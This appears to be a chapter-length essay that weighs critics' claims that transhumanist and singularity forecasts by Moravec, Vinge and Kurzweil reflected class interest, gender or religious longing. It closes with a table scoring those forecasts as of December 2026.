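About a decade after *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles returned to the subject in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus. She compared transhumanism to an obsessive lover she had repeatedly tried to break up with. She wrote that she had "naively thought" her argument about information had disposed of it for good, but the movement had since gained far more followers. She also conceded that many versions of transhumanism do not depend on the assumption she had attacked.

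Hayles therefore moved her criticism to transhumanism's individualism. Her essay for Metanexus quotes the transhumanist writer Max More, who calls death the greatest evil because it destroys the individual, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who looks forward to making anti-ageing treatments widely available. She asks how this would affect population size and limited resources, and how the young would support the old. She also thinks transhumanists seldom discuss who could afford such treatments, or what would happen to people in poor countries.

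The charge is too sweeping. The definition Hayles quotes from Bostrom includes the study of dangers and ethical questions. Vinge had passed on the warning about a sinister elite, and Moravec had proposed his tax on robot-run industry. But proposing a tax does not explain who would impose it on the robots' owners, and she was right to ask for more.

Hayles uses science fiction to restore the social setting she found missing. Moravec expected people to love intelligent machines as their children. Hayles doubts that feelings which evolved around biological reproduction would transfer so easily to machines, and contrasts his picture with Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which humans enslave the androids who might succeed them. In James Patrick Kelly's story "Mr. Boy", a son discovers that his mother died years ago and that an upload has been running her affairs ever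 since. The law in the story does not recognise uploads as persons, so he could go to court, have her declared dead and claim his inheritance.

Novels can raise questions that an account of the surgery leaves out, though they cannot show what people would actually do. Even if Moravec's operation worked perfectly, someone would have to settle whether the patient owned her house, whether her children could inherit it, and who had paid for the surgeon.

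## Critics who asked whose interests the vision served

Hayles only later asked who could afford to live for ever, when she began criticizing transhumanism's individualism. Other critics had started with that question. They argued that the forecasters, who were mostly male, white, well paid and American, expressed their own outlook in their forecasts and left out the people who would bear the burdens.

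Anyone can check the complaint about omissions by reading Moravec and Vinge. It is much harder to show that the forecasters held their beliefs because of their place in society, and most of these critics relied on published texts. One exception was the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who lived among researchers and questioned them.

### Seeing from nowhere

The historian of science Donna Haraway gave these critics a useful idea when she attacked "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere" in "Situated Knowledges" (1988). Somebody chose the orbit, the instrument and the colours of a satellite photograph, for example, even though it seems to show the earth as it is. Haraway thought people who claim to speak from no particular position usually occupy one that their society treats as normal, and so do not notice it.

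She was writing about scientific objectivity in general, but her description fits Moravec's grandest passages well. When he imagines mind spreading outward from the sun until the whole universe thinks, he does not say who is watching or who would lose their home to the expansion.

Haraway thought that everyone sees from a particular position, and that researchers become more objective by admitting where they stand and answering for what they see from there. She did not think this made their views false, but she also rejected the relativist idea that all views are equally good. On her account, Moravec's job and sex are a reason to ask what someone in another position would have noticed, but not evidence against his estimate of the brain's computing power.

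In an appendix to *The Religion of Technology*, Noble argued that the hope of recovering Adam's perfection had always been a male hope, nurtured by celibate monks and clergymen who blamed Eve for the Fall. The brotherhoods and professions that inherited it also kept women out. Noble could document this exclusion, and most of the people who forecast machine transcendence were men. But most computer scientists were men too, including those who thought the forecasts were silly, so men would have dominated the forecasting whatever had caused the belief. Noble also quotes a woman, Pamela McCorduck, praising AI as "god-like", which is awkward for his argument.

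Anne Balsamo, a feminist scholar of technology, says it is no coincidence that virtual reality emerged in the 1980s (quoted in Hollinger, 1997, *The Technobody and its Discontents*). In her account, people then saw the body as newly vulnerable to infection, feminists and others were criticising how society treated differences of sex, race and ability, and a "body-free universe" offered an escape from both. Her explanation works less well for uploading, because Moravec described his uploading operation in 1978, three years before doctors first reported AIDS. The epidemic may help to explain why readers in the late 1980s found the idea attractive, but not why Moravec thought of it.

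### The "virtual class"

In 1995 Barbrook and Cameron, two members of a media research centre at the University of Westminster, tried to identify more precisely who held such beliefs. *The Californian Ideology* described a "virtual class" of engineers, computer scientists, game developers and other skilled workers on the American West Coast. Managers could not put these people on an assembly line or replace them with machines, so they hired them on fixed-term contracts. The workers were well paid and had considerable freedom in how they worked, but no guarantee of another contract.

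Barbrook and Cameron thought that this class's beliefs resolved a conflict in its members' lives. The members had inherited the hippies' dislike of authority but depended on the market for their income. Some of their favourite writers promised that computer networks would replace big business with a community of people who gave information away. Others promised a free market without government interference. Someone who believed that technology alone would liberate everybody did not have to choose between these futures or do anything political to bring either about.

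The essay's best evidence is that believers credited computing to bold entrepreneurs, although governments had paid for much of it. In the nineteenth century, the British government put £17,470 into Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and the internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. High-tech employers and their well-paid staff had a motive for overlooking this history, because public funding of their companies would have been a good argument for taxing them. This part of the essay fits the stronger sense of "ideology" because it identifies both who benefits from the belief and what the belief hides.

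Barbrook and Cameron devote only a few paragraphs of their essay to machine transcendence, and they criticise the Extropians without naming Moravec. They describe the "post-human" as the privileges of the virtual class in biological and technological form. They compare the Extropians to the rich families in William Gibson's novels, who expect their social position to make them immortal. They also argue that the search for AI reveals a wish for slaves who would never rebel. In their account, affluent white Californians depended on poorer, darker-skinned people to work in their factories and look after their children, and feared a revolt after the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

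No AI researcher appears in the essay to confirm this, and the research programme was already more than thirty years old at the time of the riots. Moravec (1993) does provide a little support in the abstract of *The Age of Robots*, an article published a year after the riots. He expected early robots to act as "literal-minded slaves" but later ones to surpass their owners. Someone who wants a loyal slave has no use for a successor with its own goals, so this explanation fits the demand for obedient tools much better than it fits the hope that machines will take over.

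Barbrook and Cameron also made the factual claim that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines, whereas Moravec predicted the opposite. Barbrook and Cameron gave no argument for their claim, and facts about the incomes or politics of Californian programmers could not settle it.

David Hudson, a writer who agreed with much of the essay, objected that it presented the outlook of *Wired* magazine as that of a whole industry in which many ideologies were at work. Transhumanists also disagreed about politics. A New Atlantis review of a book by the head of the World Transhumanist Association reports that he hoped to unite a movement split between libertarians and progressives. If people who disagree about taxes and markets can share the same hopes for technology, those hopes do not depend on free-market politics.

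### Dery's objection to leaving

The American cultural critic Mark Dery applied this kind of argument directly to Moravec and Minsky in *Escape Velocity* (1996). The title refers to the speed a rocket needs to leave the earth for good, and Dery complained that people who expect to leave have little reason to look after the place. In his introduction, which Hollinger quotes, he calls it "a risky endgame" to trust in a technological rescue that would spare people from facing social and ecological problems. He thought such visions distracted people from the destruction of nature and the growing gap between a technical elite and minimum-wage workers.

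Dery drew most of his evidence from novels, magazines, music, performance art and interviews. He told Lovink (1996), in *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, that the typical reader of *Wired* was a man in his thirties who earned $81,000 a year, and that the magazine reassured such men that they were still teenage rebels underneath. He said he bothered with ideas he found incredible because corporate executives listened to the futurists whom *Wired* admired, and corporate lobbyists were helping to write American laws.

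This is a claim about effects, so Dery could make it without knowing anyone's motives. A sincere forecaster can help a company that wants less regulation, even if he has never thought about regulation. But Dery was speaking mainly of writers who preached free markets. He would have needed separate evidence that any executive or politician had acted on Moravec's forecasts.

He admitted to Lovink that he too was drawn to the idea of a mind that could take in all human knowledge, and of a human consciousness travelling past the edge of the universe in a space probe. He was also haunted by Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man*, in which a man is uploaded against his will and realises that he will never hold his wife and child again. The dream's appeal cannot come only from the circumstances of engineers in California, since a left-wing critic in New York also found it beautiful.

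Roger Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, was disappointed by Dery's *Escape Velocity*. Clarke (1996), in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'*, found the book's supposed theme on only about a dozen pages and thought Dery had treated a scattering of eccentrics as a trend. He was most annoyed that Dery kept raising social questions and dropping them. Dery asked, for instance, how the coming changes would affect poor old people in Los Angeles and unemployed school-leavers on Long Island, but did not go on to find out. Dery had criticised anthropologists for neglecting the social effects of what they studied, and Clarke accused him of doing the same.

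Dery's charge of distraction has a similar gap in its evidence. To support it, he would have had to show that people who expect a technological escape care less about poverty or pollution, or do less about them, than similar people who don't expect one. He could have tested this with a survey, rather than relying on quotations from the enthusiasts, which don't allow that comparison.

Dery later made the point without relying on such a survey. In io9's *“Futureshock” proves that the future really is unevenly distributed*, he observed that the very rich can increasingly afford to ignore the physical world. They can buy medical care that delays ageing, live in gated communities and avoid decaying public services, while the poor remain "inescapably embodied". This difference already exists, and it would matter even if nobody ever uploaded a mind.

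### Fieldwork in Santa Fe

For *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), the anthropologist Helmreich studied researchers in artificial life, chiefly at the Santa Fe Institute, a small private centre that scientists from the nearby weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had helped to found in 1984. He spent time at the institute, went to talks and conferences, examined the researchers' programs and interviewed them about what they thought they were making. Some believed that a program that copied itself and evolved inside a computer was a living thing, not just a model of one.

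One of the best-known programs was Tierra, by the ecologist Thomas Ray. He began with a single string of eighty computer instructions that only copied itself. Ray introduced occasional copying errors, so variants appeared and competed for space in the computer's memory. Some were parasites, too short to reproduce alone, which ran their neighbours' copying instructions.

The Frailest Thing reports that Helmreich traced the researchers' talk of computer "worlds" to biblical stories of salvation as well as creation. Noble quotes one researcher who said, "I am God to the universes I create."

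Helmreich also looked for signs of the researchers' social position in their work. Most of them were white men, and he argued that they tended to see themselves as masculine gods who made life on their own, or as explorers of a frontier full of primitive creatures. He also argued that their programs repeated familiar ideas about sex, family and race. For example, programmers who evolve solutions to a problem by mixing pieces of earlier ones usually take two "parents" at a time and call the process mating, though a computer could just as easily mix pieces from ten.

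Some of this has simpler explanations. Many species have offspring with two parents and no known species has offspring with ten, so a programmer who copies nature will probably choose two, whatever he thinks about marriage. The remark about being God also fairly describes a programmer's powers, since he can change the laws of his simulated world and switch it off whenever he likes.

Because Helmreich was there, however, he could ask a researcher what he meant by such a remark and then see whether it affected the researcher's program. Noble could not do this with Turing's joke about souls, and Barbrook and Cameron did not try it with anyone. Helmreich's evidence is therefore the best in this group, although it comes from people who made simple digital creatures and may not have cared about uploading. It supports "ideology" in the weaker sense, which does not require showing that anyone profited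 from calling a computer a universe.

### What Moravec said about work and money

Dery asked Moravec about the social implications of his vision and printed the reply in *Escape Velocity*. Moravec said these and the economic implications were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He added that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of the history of life, and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over.

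Three years after the interview with Dery reached the bookshops, *New York Press* was still summarising his advice to humans as "gracefully retire".

The reply to Dery sounds like a view from nowhere in Haraway's sense. Moravec himself gave a reason to distrust such views. When asked in a 1998 interview, *Hans Moravec*, whether humanity would have "failed as a race" if robots displaced it, he answered that the phrase implied some external standard of success, and joked, "Who knew there was going to be a test!?" But the claim that only what is left over matters also applies an external standard, one that someone living one of the unhappy lives could reasonably reject.

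Moravec gave Blair a much fuller answer a few years before his exchange with Dery, which makes him look indifferent to society. He thought the American pension system could no longer support itself, and he proposed to subsidise it from general taxation, including taxes on companies. As automation pushed people out of work, the government could lower the retirement age in stages until it reached birth.

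Blair asked what would happen to poor countries when industry no longer needed workers. Moravec thought they might gain, because they had lacked skilled industrial workers and robot factories would not need any. He suggested that a government could require a robot company to pay taxes to the local population, and that bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank could protect countries too weak to enforce this themselves. Some of the tax money might pay for hand-held teaching machines, to bring people "into the world community" rather than train them for jobs.

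When Blair suggested that labour-saving technology never delivers the better life it promises, Moravec disagreed, but he gave unions part of the credit. He said that factory owners had done very well and workers terribly in the early industrial revolution, until unions spread the benefits by spreading the work. He thought this solution had "run out of steam" and that only redistribution was left, which he accepted "despite my free-market reflexes". He saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even the best of them could not compete with the machines.

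It is therefore unfair to say that Moravec ignored society. His proposals were more specific than anything Clarke could find in Dery's book. But he said much more about who should receive money than about who would have the power to make companies pay it. People who have been retired since birth could not stop a factory by walking out, as the unions he praised could. Moravec told Blair that the plan would need "a little bit of human collusion" and international rules, but he did not explain why the owners of all the world's productive machines would obey the rules.

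Moravec's examples of countries that live on something other than their people's labour show the same weakness. He named Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and said that almost everybody there was rich. But most residents of both countries were foreigners, many of them badly paid labourers with no claim on the oil money. Moravec counted only the citizens and overlooked the people who worked for them, which is the kind of omission his critics complained about.

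Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. In passages from his 1995 *Wired* interview, held in Elon University's archive of predictions, he describes companies putting robot research stations in space to do dangerous work. One company goes bankrupt and leaves its station unsupervised. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and eventually threaten the comfortable pensioners on earth. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec planned to keep the earth for people who stayed human. Anyone who wanted to "eat of the tree of knowledge" would have to leave, according to a passage quoted in *Disquieting transhumanism*, a post on an Extropian mailing list. This is an odd plan for a privileged class to make for itself, because it banishes the most powerful people and leaves the planet to everyone else.

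His answers to Dery and Blair can both be sincere, because they concern different periods. He wanted everybody to have an income while humans were still in charge, and he did not think human welfare would matter to the final outcome. A worker about to lose their job would have good reason to care mainly about the first period and to want more detail about it.

### Whether the advantage explains the belief

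Moravec's proposed tax on future robot factories is hard to reconcile with Barbrook and Cameron's claim that redistribution went against the short-term interests of the virtual class. They could reply that such a tax would cost a professor of robotics very little. This may be true, but if class interest can explain both support for redistribution and opposition to it, we can predict little about a person's beliefs from their class.

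More generally, the fact that someone would gain from a prediction does not show that they made it for that reason. Suppose a woman who owns a house on a hill predicts that the valley below will flood. If people believe her, her house will become more valuable. This is a good reason to check her rainfall records, but showing that she made the prediction for money would require evidence that people on the hill predict floods more often than people in the valley who have seen the same records, or that she changed her mind after she moved.

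Such comparisons give the critics only limited support. McCarthy ran an AI laboratory and had much the same social position as Moravec and Minsky, but he did not share Moravec's confidence in faster computers. Joseph Weizenbaum worked at MIT, as Minsky did, but did not want judgement left to machines at all. People in very different positions have also imagined machine successors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds the idea in the English novelist George Eliot, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek and Samuel Butler, a Victorian who had farmed sheep in New Zealand. None of them belonged to a virtual class. But they wrote satire and warnings, so their work shows that many kinds of people can think of the idea, not that they would welcome it.

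Minsky's informal polls are slightly better evidence for the critics, because his scientist friends were keener on very long lives than his general audiences. But people who enjoy their work may well want centuries of it, and they need not be protecting their wealth.

The critics also seldom said exactly what the forecasters stood to gain. Moravec predicted that machines would take everyone's jobs, including roboticists', and Vinge thought they might kill everyone. Such forecasts could still bring a researcher grants, readers or comfort about dying, but each of these would need its own evidence. Grant applications and budgets could show whether talk of transcendence attracted money, but not whether it made anyone less afraid of death.

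A vision that benefits its believers can also benefit other people. Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) answers an article that listed better health through medical breakthroughs among the technologies only privileged white men could want. It suggests asking someone whose chronic pain has kept them indoors for years whether they want such breakthroughs. A poor and sick person has more to gain from a treatment than the comfortable engineer who may have been the first with the leisure to imagine it.

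Some critics doubted that the poor would ever get the treatment. The Frailest Thing quotes Noble's line that the promise of restored perfection "was never meant to be universal", and the blog adds that only the few who could afford it would be saved. If the cost of computing falls a thousandfold every ten or twenty years, as Moravec claims, an uploading machine that only a millionaire can buy in one decade may be within most people's reach a decade or two later. But surgeons' fees, electricity and ownership of the machines might not get cheaper at the same rate, and some people would die before they could afford the procedure.

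Most of these objections do not undermine Dery's claim about effects, because a belief can serve powerful people whatever its origin. This version of the charge is also the easiest to apply to the present. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), for example, discusses the beliefs of technology leaders alongside their companies' pursuit of profit. But to support the claim, a critic has to find a decision in a boardroom or legislature that a forecast changed. For Moravec's forecasts, the obvious place to look would be the files of his funders, the Navy and DARPA.

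## Whether a likeness to religion counts against a forecast

The most popular comparison between the singularity and religion is a joke that calls it "the rapture for nerds", after the moment when Jesus is supposed to take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The journalist John Horgan credited the joke to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Horgan himself called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008). Journalists and even friends kept asking Vinge whether his idea was just another religious apocalypse.

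The joke suggests that a forecast is probably false if it sounds like a religious belief, but a critic who makes this argument has to say what the resemblance is evidence of.

### The forecasters' reply

Someone who rejects a claim solely because of where it came from, or why people hold it, commits the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler studied the planets because he believed that God had designed the heavens on a geometrical plan. In 1596 this belief led him to propose, wrongly, that five nested regular solids explained the spacing of the planets. It also sustained him through the years of calculation that showed him that planets move in ellipses. Since the same belief motivated his work on both theories, astronomers could tell which was right only by observing the planets.

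In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge said that all sorts of apocalyptic visions were in circulation but that his own was "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as clever as themselves, they would soon make even cleverer ones, or cause them to be made. A critic can argue that the first step is impossible or that the second does not follow, without mentioning salvation. Vinge also said that if he had a time machine he would go fifty years ahead, when either the singularity would have happened or people would probably know in detail why it could not.

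In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, more than a decade after his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge listed several things that might prevent the Singularity, which people who await the Rapture don't usually do for their own prediction. He considered nuclear war the most likely. Engineers might also never learn how to connect the parts of a powerful computer into a mind, which he thought was the source of most thoughtful doubt. Or single neurons might do far more computing than Moravec had assumed.

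Vinge shared the wish that critics attribute to believers. He told Kelly that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever". But he went on to argue that a mind that kept growing would dilute its original self, like a thimble of dye poured into the Atlantic. Even if the wish influenced his reasoning, he still reached a conclusion that was unwelcome to him.

Doctorow wrote in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that he could not decide whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Kurzweil, who usually answered such questions with measurements, told him that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. A neuroscientist could show that these claims were exaggerated without knowing anything about Kurzweil's hopes.

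Some critics accept this reply. A writer for the sceptics' blog Skepchick loved the line about a "rapture of the geeks" but set it aside while researching the idea, so that impressions of the believers would not affect the conclusions. Geraci, who made the most detailed comparison with religious texts, left open whether the predictions were accurate.

### The record of failed prophecies

The likeness could still matter if it places the forecast in a class with a bad record. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* observes that people in every age have longed to escape death, and advises readers to remember this when considering the singularity. Prophets have often announced that the present world was about to end. Thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller, for instance, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. All such dates so far have passed without the predicted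 event, so a new forecast of the same kind should start with a very low probability, before anyone examines its details.

Judging a forecast by the record of similar ones is a reasonable starting point, and insurers price new drivers in much the same way. But it is hard to decide which forecasts are similar. In 1900, human flight was also an ancient dream with a long record of failure, but light engines had recently improved its chances. Moravec could point to a similar change in the price of computing, but he had no comparable evidence that a copied brain would preserve the person.

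Forecasts about AI have a poor record. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello listed several in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Good had expected superhuman machines by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that they would come in 2021. Neither prediction came true. Turing had expected computers to do well in his imitation game by 2000, and they could not. But language models have since passed tests of that kind, about a quarter of a century late, so his forecast does not belong with prophecies that never come true.

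How believers respond after a predicted date passes is also informative. When Christ did not appear in 1844, some of Miller's followers decided that he had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, where nobody could check. Vinge similarly told Marshall, in *time will tell*, that if more and more people claimed an "Invisible Singularity" had taken place, enthusiasts would probably be defending themselves against the absence of a real one. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he said that it would be "very obvious", so he could hardly claim success if nothing visible happens.

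### Missing steps

A dramatic ending can distract readers from gaps in the argument for it. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote that the "bold incredibility" of the singularity "pushes aside incredulity".

Doctorow found a gap of this kind in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book suggested that, given a detailed brain scan and plenty of computing power, programmers could evolve a working model of the mind by generating huge numbers of candidate programs, keeping the best, varying them at random and repeating. This works well for programs that sort lists of numbers, because a computer can easily tell which ones sort best. But the programs improve only if the computer can pick the best ones, and it has no obvious way to tell which of a trillion brain models is most like a conscious mind, let alone most like a particular person.

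Kurzweil admitted that this was "a sleight of hand" and said that his next book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), dealt with the problem properly. He expected scientists to have realistic models of every brain region, and to understand how they worked, within about twenty years. That period has passed, and scientists do not have such models.

The resemblance to religion may have made Doctorow suspicious, but he found the gap because he knew how evolutionary programs work. Critics can also leave gaps in their arguments. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes IEEE Spectrum's complaint about Kurzweil's "gaping, take-my-word-for-it extrapolations". Just before this complaint, IEEE Spectrum discusses his conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely. It says a journalist may reject this conclusion "because we all know it's wrong", a claim readers have to take on trust.

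### When a motive should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a forecaster's motive should matter. Suppose a reader has 100 bold forecasts about technology, of which 20 will come true, but she does not know which.

A careful engineer endorses 16 of the 20 true forecasts and 16 of the 80 false ones. Half of her 32 endorsements are correct, so her endorsement raises the probability that a forecast is true from 20% to 50%.

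Another engineer badly wants to live for ever and endorses nearly everything that might help. He endorses 18 of the true forecasts and 72 of the false ones, or 90% of each. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a forecast is true once he has endorsed it:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2

Suppose a reader is 20% confident in a forecast, and it is then endorsed by a man whose motive makes him as likely to endorse a false forecast as a true one. Her confidence should stay at 20%. If she had mistaken him for a careful engineer and raised her confidence to 50%, learning about his motive should bring it back to 20%, but no lower, because his endorsement isn't evidence against the forecast either.

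| What the reader relies on | True forecasts that pass | False forecasts that pass | Probability that a forecast that passes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful engineer's word | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% |
| The word of a somewhat wishful engineer | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 27% |
| The word of a very wishful engineer | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 20% |
| Price records she has checked herself | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% |

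In the last row, the wishful engineer gives the reader a set of price records. If she can check that they are accurate and that he has not left out the inconvenient ones, his motive doesn't matter, and they are as good as the same records from the careful engineer.

The argument from failed prophecies instead changes the starting figure of 20%. If only 2 forecasts in 100 came true, the careful engineer's endorsement would still leave the probability below 8%. Putting a forecast in the wrong class can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging the forecaster's character.

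Moravec's hardware forecast rested mainly on prices that anyone could look up, so his hopes for immortality were almost irrelevant to it. Those hopes mattered more to his confidence that an upload would survive as the same person, which nobody could check. Kurzweil's timetable also deserves some suspicion. As Doctorow notes, Kurzweil co-wrote a book on how baby boomers could stay alive until technology made them immortal, and he is a baby boomer. Wishful thinking would tend to produce a date that comes just in time for the forecaster. An honest calculation might produce the same date, but a reader should check it with particular care.

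### The charge of fideism

Bringsjord and colleagues accused believers in the singularity of fideism, which means believing on faith with little or no evidence. They compared the singularity to miracles such as the resurrection of Jesus, because both are momentous, unseen and remote in time. In their scheme, a rationalist believes in such an event because of a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, an empiricist believes because of direct observation, and a fideist believes without either.

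They then examined the main argument for the singularity, which philosopher David Chalmers had developed from Good's:

1. Humans will create artificial intelligence that matches their own.
2. That intelligence will create one that surpasses humans.
3. The surpassing intelligence will create a superintelligence.
4. Therefore there will be a superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so Bringsjord and colleagues attacked its premises. They said the first is not certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. They also did not think it was probable, because a sharp toddler in 2012 could still make "a mockery" of any computer at conversation. And no computer could take a mathematical description of a function and write a program to compute it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory programming class.

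Bringsjord and colleagues also complained that believers in the singularity never explained what a superhuman machine could do, apart from work faster. Programmers already know a method that would play perfect chess on a fast enough computer, so Bringsjord and colleagues would not be impressed by aliens who merely had the computer. They concluded that the believers were fideists, but they did not rule out the singularity.

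Vinge replied in the same volume that people who plan for future technology can rarely get proof or direct observation. He advised them to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of the people involved relied on faith, because entrepreneurs without faith would fail less often but also invent less. By superhuman he meant, for example, a machine that could pass Turing's test and then run much faster. He thought the computers of 2012 could probably write simple programs from mathematical descriptions.

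Michael Anissimov, who also replied, thought the sceptics were the ones with a motive. In his view, people start from an intuition that humans are special and then look for arguments to support it, such as the idea that brains can outdo any ordinary computer. He noted that science had already overturned similar beliefs, such as that humans are separate from the animals. But neither a sceptic's wish to be special nor a believer's wish to live for ever shows that their view is wrong.

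Nobody can observe a future event, so a forecast has to be justified by probable premises. An astronomer's prediction of next year's eclipses easily meets that standard. The charge of fideism therefore depends heavily on the two tests that Bringsjord and colleagues chose, and computers now pass both. Language models converse far better than a toddler. They also write working programs from descriptions in mathematics or plain English, and AI produces most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. People who accepted the first premise in 2012 may have been relying on faith, but the evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues said was missing is now available to support it.

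The other premises need separate support. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds the case for a singularity surprisingly thin. He examines its steps, beginning with the claim that machines will become able to improve themselves. The strength of his objections does not depend on whether people who believe in the singularity are religious or fear death.

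### Proudfoot on software immortals

In the same collection, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's essay "Software Immortals" focuses on the promise of eternal life, which it calls "techno-supernaturalism". In the 1950s and 1960s the biologist Julian Huxley called for a new religion allied with science, and Proudfoot thinks Kurzweil has supplied one. Kurzweil writes that the singularity, like the sun, is best seen by squinting. St Anselm wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God lives was too bright for him to look at directly.

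Proudfoot also compares Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" to the writing of Maimonides, the twelfth-century rabbi, who promised a bliss in the world to come that no living person could comprehend. Bostrom says much the same about posthuman life. Proudfoot objects that if only posthumans can understand the promise, the rest of us learn very little about the future from it. This is a good objection to treating the letter as a prediction, whether or not it resembles Maimonides's promise.

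Proudfoot's criticism of Kurzweil is more precise. He holds that a person is a pattern, but concedes that a perfect copy made while he was still alive would not be him. These beliefs conflict, yet he writes that "despite these dilemmas" he still accepts the pattern view. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false.

She also describes Kurzweil's willingness to accept an upload as conscious if it seemed conscious as faith, since he thinks no scientific test could prove it. This is less persuasive, because by that standard almost everyone has faith. As Kurzweil told Doctorow, people already assume without a test that other human beings are conscious.

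The physicist Frank Tipler tried to improve the pattern view by saying that people at different times are the same person if their patterns are sufficiently close. Proudfoot shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a woman's pattern at 50 is close enough to her patterns at 20 and at 80, but those two are not close enough to each other. On Tipler's view, the woman of 20 is the woman of 50, who is the woman of 80. It follows that the woman of 20 is the woman of 80, but his rule also implies that she is not.

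Proudfoot considers whether fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, might help. It could then be 0.7 true that an upload is the same person as the patient. This removes the contradiction, but somebody would have to explain what it means to survive to degree 0.7, and she doubts that partial survival is what people want from immortality.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen replied that this was "analytic nitpicking". He pointed out that almost everything about him had changed since birth, yet he was still Francis Heylighen because the changes had been continuous. The same standard counts against bringing back the dead, since a simulation built decades after a person's death has no continuity with that person. Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot on this point, and thought that religion had directly inspired promises to bring back the dead.

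Proudfoot also asks why superintelligent machines would want to bring anyone back. Tipler thinks they may feel obliged to honour their human ancestors, but she answers that they may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

At the end of her essay, Proudfoot suggests that belief in the singularity may serve as a treatment for the fear of death. She draws on terror management theory, the psychological theory that people control this fear partly by believing in immortality. In a footnote, she adds that this does not show the singularity hypothesis is false. Her other arguments do not depend on this suggestion, since any contradiction in the pattern view would remain whether or not people feared death.

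### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec and Vinge gave dates, so readers can compare many of their forecasts with what has happened. The table shows how those forecasts stood as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer that carries out 10 trillion instructions per second | Before 2010 | Arrived in 2003 |
| The same power in a $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Arrived around 2017 |
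| 100 trillion instructions per second in a personal computer | Before 2030 | Arrived in 2025, at a higher price |
| General-purpose robots | About 2000 | Most robots do one kind of job |
| Robots with a general simulator of the world | About 2020 | Not in ordinary household use |
| Superb reasoning programs for sale | About 2030 | Already for sale |
| Machines that equal human intellect | By 2040 | Ahead of people in some fields, behind in others |
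| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| Human uploading | The coming decades | No human case |

Moravec's hardware forecasts did very well. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers, for about $5 million, to make just over 10 trillion calculations per second. By 2011, according to Raritania (2011), the fastest supercomputer was making 8.2 quadrillion, over 800 times Moravec's original figure for the brain. In 2017, Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that could make about 11 trillion calculations per second, and in 2025 it released a $1,999 card that could make about 105 trillion. These cards do simple arithmetic in parallel, which is not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but on his trend even a tenfold difference would move the dates by only a few years.

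Brain-scale hardware did not produce human-level intelligence by itself. The fastest computers had long passed both of Moravec's estimates when Bringsjord and colleagues made their remark about toddlers, but researchers still had to find methods that made good use of the power. Vinge had told Reason magazine that connecting the parts would probably take "mucho human genius", and that fast enough hardware was only a reason for more optimism.

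Moravec's robots are well behind schedule. In 1989 Moravec expected a general-purpose robot that would eventually cost less than a small car and run software from many suppliers. He imagined that a firm founded by former cleaners might sell a program for cleaning bathrooms, and that a chef might help write one for cooking gourmet meals. Robots now vacuum floors, move goods around warehouses and drive taxis, but each does only one kind of job. In 2026 Gwern still described robots as struggling with ordinary physical tasks.

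He also expected machines to learn to move and see first and to acquire advanced reasoning last, but language models learned to reason, write and program without bodies. His prediction is surprising because Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception is harder for machines than reasoning. But the conventional AI industry did produce the "superb intellectual capabilities" he expected from it, and companies already sell them online. The companies developed these capabilities by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, whereas he had expected the industry to continue with its older methods.

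Vinge stood by his window of 2005 to 2030 when he spoke to Reason more than a decade after setting it. He had also predicted that the technical means for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. The second prediction is hard to judge because nobody can say which techniques are sufficient until somebody succeeds with them.

Today's AI systems often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved open problems in mathematics. When Marshall asked whether people might fail to notice a singularity, Vinge imagined someone with enhanced intelligence waking up to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as obvious as balancing a cheque book. Today's systems can find proofs for their users, but they haven't made anyone's mind that much sharper.

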